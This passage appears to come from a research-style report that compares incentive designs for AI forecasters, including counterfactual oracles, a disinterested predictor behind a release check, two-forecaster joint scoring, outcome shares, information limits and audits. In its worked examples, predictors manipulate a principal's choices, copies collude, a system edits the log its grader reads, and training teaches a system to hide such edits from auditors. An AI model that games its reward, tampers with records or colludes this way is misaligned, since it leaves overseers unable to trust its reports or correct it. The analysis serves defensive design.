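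For a warning, it is often more useful to know what would happen without the forecast. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) argues that when people ask an oracle about future risks, they want predictions that lead them to prevent those risks. In the septic shock example, a counterfactual oracle would learn only from patients whose warnings had stayed hidden. If doctors treated only the patients they were warned about, it would keep reporting a 40% risk even after its warnings had cut the actual rate to 10%.

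The main drawback of the design is the harm to patients whose warnings are hidden. If the hospital hid 1% of the warnings for 1,000 high-risk patients, ten would go without treatment and about three more patients would go into shock as a result. The ten would be a random comparison group, with the same ethical problem, and the oracle would have only ten graded answers to learn from. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* proposes a variant in which erasures happen only in the model the system uses for planning. The hospital would not have to hide any real warnings, but the forecasts would then depend on how well that model represented a world without them.

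The design also restricts what people can ask. The automated grader must be able to check the answer, so asking whether a treatment works is useful only if someone will test the treatment even when the answer stays hidden. After an erasure, nobody may put the same question to a second oracle. If the first oracle predicted that someone would, it would forecast a world in which people had read the second oracle's answer. A doctor who needed the erased answer might find this rule hard to follow.

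Armstrong and O'Rourke also propose letting the oracle choose only from a short list of approved answers. An oracle limited to five bits has 32 possible answers, and people could check that each is safe. But if two such oracles each supply half of a longer answer, there are 1,024 combinations, which nobody has checked. A short answer can also be self-fulfilling, for example if it predicts which share will rise most.

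*Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* (2026) cites an older argument, which Armstrong co-wrote, that isolating an AI system offers little safety if its goals conflict with those of its users. The counterfactual oracle partly addresses this problem because it changes what the system gains from its answers as well as confining it. But it works only if the system pursues the reward its designers chose and can't tamper with the grader.

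### A predictor with no stake in the outcome

Bengio and colleagues hope to train a disinterested predictor, one that never develops goals of its own. They would first use software to rewrite most of the training text as a record of who said what. If a website claims that the Earth is flat, the data would state only that the website made the claim. The predictor would have to estimate separately whether the claim was true, as part of explaining why someone made it. They aim for the predictor to learn about the world from people's writing without learning to imitate the writers, including their goals.

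The predictor would then learn to approximate the probabilities that follow from a fixed dataset and a set of starting assumptions. Its training must not depend on the effects of its answers, so developers couldn't choose between saved versions by comparing their accuracy after release. They could add later outcomes to the dataset for a new training run, but only as more evidence for the predictor to explain.

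Before releasing an answer, separate software would query the predictor for the probability of a specified harm if the answer is released and if it is withheld. The software would convert each probability p to log odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), and withhold the answer if releasing it would raise the log odds by more than a set threshold.

In the bank example, a forecast of either 10% or 90% would be accurate once published. If the chance of a run is 20% with no forecast, publishing 90% would raise the log odds of a run by about 3.6, so the check would probably block it. Publishing 10% would lower the log odds, so the check would allow it. Bengio and colleagues also allow the software to apply audited criteria and choose a safer forecast when several would be accurate.

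Their main theorem limits the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor, meaning one whose answers would raise the risk of the specified harm too much over its whole period of use, despite the check. The chance is at most

C × R.

R is the largest share of dangerous predictors, before training, in any group of predictors with similar training error. C is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share. If R were one in a million and C were 100, the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor would be at most one in 10,000.

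The theorem follows almost directly from these definitions, so the important question is whether R and C are small. Bengio and colleagues argue that R is small because serious harm would take many coordinated mistakes. In their example, a predictor screens a mental-health chatbot's replies, and serious harm would require it to miss 100 dangerous replies to each of 100 users. If each miss had an independent chance of 1%, the chance of all 10,000 would be 10 to the power of −20,000. They argue that C is small because training contains no signal that favours harmful predictors.

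Bengio and colleagues say that the chatbot figure is only an illustration and that the theorem doesn't assume independence. Still, the figure shows where the argument seems most open to doubt. A single false belief, such as that a certain style of conversation is harmless, could produce all 10,000 misses. They also acknowledge that nobody can compute R or C directly in practice. Finding many dangerous predictors in a search could show that R was too large, but finding none wouldn't prove that it was small.

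The bound covers only harm from hidden goals in the predictor itself, not deliberate misuse, mistakes caused by too little data, or harm from several predictors affecting one another. The safety argument also depends on an ideal predictor being safe behind the same check, which isn't guaranteed. For example, if each release adds 0.01 to the log odds of a harm that starts with a 1% chance, and these effects add up, 300 releases raise the chance to about 17%. Bengio and colleagues mention a running risk budget as one possible answer. The check also assumes that silence is safe, which isn't true for a hospital warning system.

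The evidence so far is theoretical. Bengio and colleagues set out what the data preparation must achieve but don't provide a finished method, and they report no tests of a trained system.

Even a perfectly disinterested predictor could become part of an agent. Someone could write a program that uses it to find which of 1,000 emails is most likely to make a supplier deliver on time, then sends that email. The predictor would still have no goal, but the program would be choosing actions for their effects. If developers rewarded the whole system for a low estimate of risk, the system would have the same incentive to edit the site log as the predictor in the shop example. Bengio and colleagues state that their guarantee doesn't cover agents built this way.

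### Two forecasters for one driver

People use some forecasts to choose what to do. The driver in the earlier example had a 50% chance of arriving on time by Route A and 25% by Route B. A forecaster rewarded for accuracy scored better by falsely giving Route A a 20% chance, which sent the driver along the more predictable Route B. Hudson builds on a 2010 proof by Othman and Sandholm that covers the case of one forecaster. They proved that if the principal always takes the action that looks best, no scoring rule that treats all outcomes alike can reliably lead to the best action.

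Hudson's *joint scoring* uses two forecasters and gives each one the other's penalty minus its own. Suppose the driver takes a route with a true chance q of arriving on time, and the forecasters had reported p₁ and p₂ for it. Under the Brier score, the first forecaster's expected reward is

(p₂ − q)² − (p₁ − q)².

The unpredictability of the route, q(1 − q), adds the same amount to both forecasters' penalties, so it cancels out. If both forecasters are equally accurate, each has an expected score of zero on either route and no reason to prefer the more predictable one.

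When the forecasters disagree about a route, the driver in Hudson's main version believes the more optimistic forecast. The table shows the results when both forecasters know the true chances.

| False forecasts | Route taken | First forecaster's expected reward | Second forecaster's expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | A | 0 | 0 |
| First gives Route A 20% | A | −0.09 | 0.09 |
| Both give Route A 20% | B | 0 | 0 |
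| First gives Route B 60% | B | −0.1225 | 0.1225 |

If both forecasters understate Route A, either can gain 0.09 by forecasting it honestly, so this isn't an equilibrium. Hudson proves that in every equilibrium, the driver takes the best route and both forecasts for it are honest. Forecasts for the other route can still be wrong, because nobody tests them, but the forecasters gain nothing by making them wrong.

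An advantage of this design is that the driver can look at the forecasts and choose, without having to express their preferences as a formula. Hudson also proves that, among rules that treat outcomes and forecasters alike, only zero-sum rules work this way, so developers are unlikely to get the right incentives by accident.

The options have to be specific. If a professor asks for forecasts about several restaurants without naming a dish, a forecast can still influence what the professor orders. Listing every dish could produce a huge number of options, but the professor can repeatedly split them in half and ask which half is better. With 1,000 options, this takes about ten comparisons.

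Hudson tested joint scoring in a simulation with eight actions and eight outcomes. The training deliberately let the model learn from its influence on the principal's choice. With ordinary scoring, the model became more accurate about the actions the principal took, but its accuracy across all eight actions rose early and then fell. The principal's results also stopped improving early. With joint scoring, both kinds of accuracy rose and the principal's results kept improving.

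In a second experiment, Hudson started with a model that had already learned to manipulate the choice. Joint scoring reduced the manipulation, most of all when the two forecasts came from the same model with different parts randomly switched off. That version also worked better than removing the reward for influence. Hudson suspects that the differing forecasts led the principal to try more actions. The simulation was small and its principal had fixed preferences, so it is a useful check on the theory but weak evidence about large language models advising real people.

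### When one forecaster knows more, or both cooperate

Hudson's proofs assume that both forecasters know the same things. Suppose instead that the second forecaster wrongly believes Route B has a 60% chance, and that the driver averages the two forecasts, which is another method Hudson studies. If the first forecaster honestly reports 25%, the average is 42.5%, so the driver takes Route A and both forecasters expect zero.

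But if the first forecaster reports 41%, the average for Route B rises to 50.5% and the driver takes it. The first forecaster then expects a reward of about 0.097, because its forecast is wrong by much less than its rival's. It gains from the other forecaster's ignorance by sending the driver on the worse route. Believing the more optimistic forecast wouldn't help, since the driver would then accept the 60%.

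Using two copies of one model makes the forecasters' knowledge more equal but may also make it easier for them to cooperate. In the table, both forecasters expect a score of zero whether they are both honest or both give Route A 20%. If their owner collected tolls on Route B, they could send the driver there without lowering their scores. Each could gain 0.09 by defecting, but a copy that expects the other to make the same choice would expect no gain from doing so. The competition therefore depends on each copy trying to outscore the other and having no other interest in the outcome.

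A principal with only one forecaster can sometimes give it a reason to be honest about every option by choosing at random. Oesterheld and Conitzer describe a method from earlier work in which the principal takes every action with some probability and divides the forecaster's score by the probability of the action taken. If the driver takes Route B on 1% of mornings, the forecaster's score counts 100 times as much on those mornings. This is fine for a commute, but not when one of the options is a dangerous operation, because the principal would sometimes have to choose it.

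### Paying a share of the principal's gain

The designs so far are meant to make the predictor indifferent to what happens. But a company that wants its predictor to chase suppliers needs it to prefer an on-time opening, ideally while taking into account the trouble that the chasing causes.

Suppose the shop's owner values an on-time opening at 100 and gives the predictor 10% of the project's value, after subtracting 20 if staff have to take night deliveries. With no action, the chance of opening on time is 40%, so the predictor expects 4. Chasing the suppliers raises that chance to 90% but requires night deliveries, so the project's expected value is 90 − 20 = 70. The predictor then expects 7, or 4.5 after its own costs. This is more than 4, so it acts. The company's total expected cost falls from 60 without a predictor to 37, made up of 10 in expected loss, 20 for deliveries and 7 in pay.

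If the night deliveries cost the company 60 instead of 20, chasing suppliers would leave the predictor with only 0.5, so it would do nothing. The predictor on a fixed premium would still order the deliveries. A predictor that receives a share of the whole gain takes account of burdens that an insurer's claims leave out, as long as someone measures them.

A small share can also be too weak to make the predictor act when it should. If the deliveries cost 30, chasing suppliers would raise the project's value by 20, but the predictor would not do it, because its share of that is only 2 and acting costs it 2.5. The company and the predictor would both miss an opportunity, as the car owner and insurer did when neither had enough at stake to buy a lock for 150. A larger share would solve this but leave less for the company.

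Oesterheld and Conitzer show how selling shares can also reveal the predictor's estimate. Suppose the company offers ten shares that each pay 1 if the shop opens on time. The first costs 0.05, and each one after that costs 0.10 more. The predictor buys until the next share costs more than it expects the share to pay, so it buys four if it believes the chance is 40% and nine if it believes the chance is 90%. Because it owns shares, it also gains if the shop opens on time.

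The company can't also pay the adviser for accurate probabilities of each possible result without distorting the advice. Suppose it asks which builder to hire and how likely each of ten opening dates is. All ten dates are equally likely with the best builder, while the shop always opens on the last date with the worst. In a version of the Brier score where higher is better, an honest forecast earns 0.1 on average for the best builder and 1 for the worst, so an adviser paid by this score would recommend the worst builder.

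The company might be able to divide the work between two experts. In one of Oesterheld and Conitzer's examples, the first expert sometimes knows the best action and the second knows the odds for every action. When the first expert recommends an action, the principal takes it and pays the first expert in proportion to the result. The second expert is then scored on how accurately they forecast that result. This is safe because the forecast can't change the decision. If the second expert could also delay the shop, the accuracy score would again reward sabotage.

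Hudson objects that a principal may be unable to state what they value precisely enough to pay a share of it. An outcome might also change the principal's preferences or make it harder for them to report honestly. This seems a serious problem for AI systems, because the language models trained on simulated users' ratings learned to give harmful advice that raised those ratings. Rewarding a system with a share of the principal's reported satisfaction would encourage the same behaviour.

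The closest tool in insurance is the deductible, but it gives a policyholder little reason to install sprinklers if a fire would still cause damage above the deductible. A percentage share avoids this weakness because every reduction in damage increases the predictor's reward. Both work by giving someone a stake in the result, so neither helps if an AI system doesn't pursue the reward it was given.

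### Limiting what a hostile system could do

In *Friend or Foe*, Fudenberg and Liang (2026) consider a principal who doesn't know whether an AI system is on their side. The system decides who gets a treatment that helps some people and harms others. The principal can fix how many people it treats and restrict the information it uses to choose them. Each person helped counts as 1 and each person harmed as −1.

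Suppose a treatment would help 400 of 900 patients and harm the other 500. The principal knows these totals but not which patients it would help. If a system with perfect information must treat 400 people, a friendly one helps 400 and a hostile one harms 400. Reducing the number treated to 150 reduces both figures to 150. Fudenberg and Liang prove that with unrestricted information, adjusting the number treated never improves this tradeoff, so each unit of possible gain still brings one unit of possible loss.

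Restricting the system's information can improve the result for the principal. Suppose the data can identify people who are certain to benefit from treatment, but can't identify any group in which fewer than a third would benefit. If the system treats 150 people, a friendly one helps all 150. A hostile one helps at least 50 and harms at most 100, for a net result of −50 at worst. A principal who gives the worst case a weight of 5/8 and the best case 3/8 would value this arrangement at 25, compared with −100 for unrestricted data with 400 treatments and zero for treating nobody.

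When a treatment is more likely to harm than help, Fudenberg and Liang would let the system see evidence of clear benefit but limit evidence of clear harm, which a hostile system could use to choose whom to harm. When the treatment usually helps, they would let the system see evidence of clear harm but limit evidence of clear benefit. They also find that a cautious principal should rely on the system only for groups whose chance of benefit is close to 50%. In their example, that chance is 4/9 for young adults, 7/10 for the middle-aged and 1/10 for the oldest patients. As the principal becomes more cautious, it stops using the system first for the oldest patients, then for the middle-aged.

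These results assume that the principal knows how often the treatment helps in each group and can guarantee how much the data reveal. That guarantee may be the hardest part in practice, because a capable system could work out a hidden diagnosis from a list of medicines. The model also assumes the system is either entirely friendly or entirely hostile, and it covers only one decision, so the principal never learns from experience. Fudenberg and Liang haven't tested the model on real systems.

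A limit can be useful even when the system isn't hostile, as with the AI scheduler that cancels too many night deliveries. If the wholesaler allowed at most 60 cancellations a year, the scheduler would prevent the most accidents by choosing the 60 icy nights. Even if it chose badly, the cancelled deliveries would cost only 2, compared with 10 for a full ban. The wholesaler would need to know roughly how many icy nights to expect, but not how the scheduler chose them.

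### Separate records and audits

Most of these designs depend on somebody recording the outcome correctly. The predictor with a 10% share expects 4.5 after chasing suppliers. If the company relied on a site log that the predictor could edit at a cost of 1, the predictor could change the log to show that the shop opened on time, collect 10 and keep 9. Raising its share would increase the reward for both honest work and editing the log.

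One lesson from insurance is that the person affected by a record should not control it, as when doctors report workplace injuries directly. OWE-Bench applied this to AI agents by using a separate grader. Joint scoring may add a little protection if the two forecasters are not cooperating copies, because a false outcome that helps one hurts the other, which then has a reason to expose it.

An audit makes altering the record less profitable. If the company fined the predictor 50 for every edit it caught, it would have to catch more than 9% of them before the predictor earned more by chasing suppliers than by altering the record. For an AI system, the fine would be a penalty during training, which could also teach the system to make edits that auditors miss. Google's training run had a similar result when a grader penalised shortcuts it read about. Developers can reduce this danger by keeping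 some audits out of training, but if they discard every version that fails those audits, they may still be selecting for systems that hide their edits.

Fudenberg and Liang point out that totals are easier to audit than individual decisions. American regulators, for example, look at hiring and loan approval rates for different groups when deciding what to investigate. The wholesaler could check the number of cancelled deliveries against fuel bills. That would show whether the scheduler had kept to its limit, but not whether it had cancelled deliveries on the right nights.

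A principal will usually need to combine these measures. The shop's owner might pay a share of the project's full value, ask staff how the night deliveries burden them, and have someone else record the opening date. The table compares how each measure deals with four problems: rewards for making outcomes worse, burdens that nobody counts, altered records, and prevention that hides the original risk.

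| Design | Wrong direction | Uncounted burdens | Altered records | Lost evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual oracle | Removes the reward for influencing readers | No help | Needs a secure grader | Hidden answers show what happens without a forecast |
| Disinterested predictor with a release check | Training gives no reward for influence, and the check can block specified harms | Helps only with harms the check names | Training gives no reward for later tampering, but a surrounding agent could have one | Can estimate the risk without its forecast if the data are good enough |
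| Joint scoring | Removes the reward for predictable actions if knowledge is equal and forecasters compete | Principal can weigh any burden the forecasts include | Little help | No help unless the principal sometimes chooses at random |
| Share of the principal's gain | Rewards better outcomes | Helps if the gain includes them | Rewards inflated results | No help |
| Limits on actions and information | Limits the damage | Limits the total burden | No help | Little help, because the system chooses whom to treat |
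| Deductible | Gives the policyholder a reason to prevent losses | No help | No help | No help |
| Separate records | No help | Help if they include burdens | Make tampering harder | Help if they include interventions |
| Audits | No help | Help if auditors ask those affected | Make tampering more costly | Help if auditors test some prevented cases safely |
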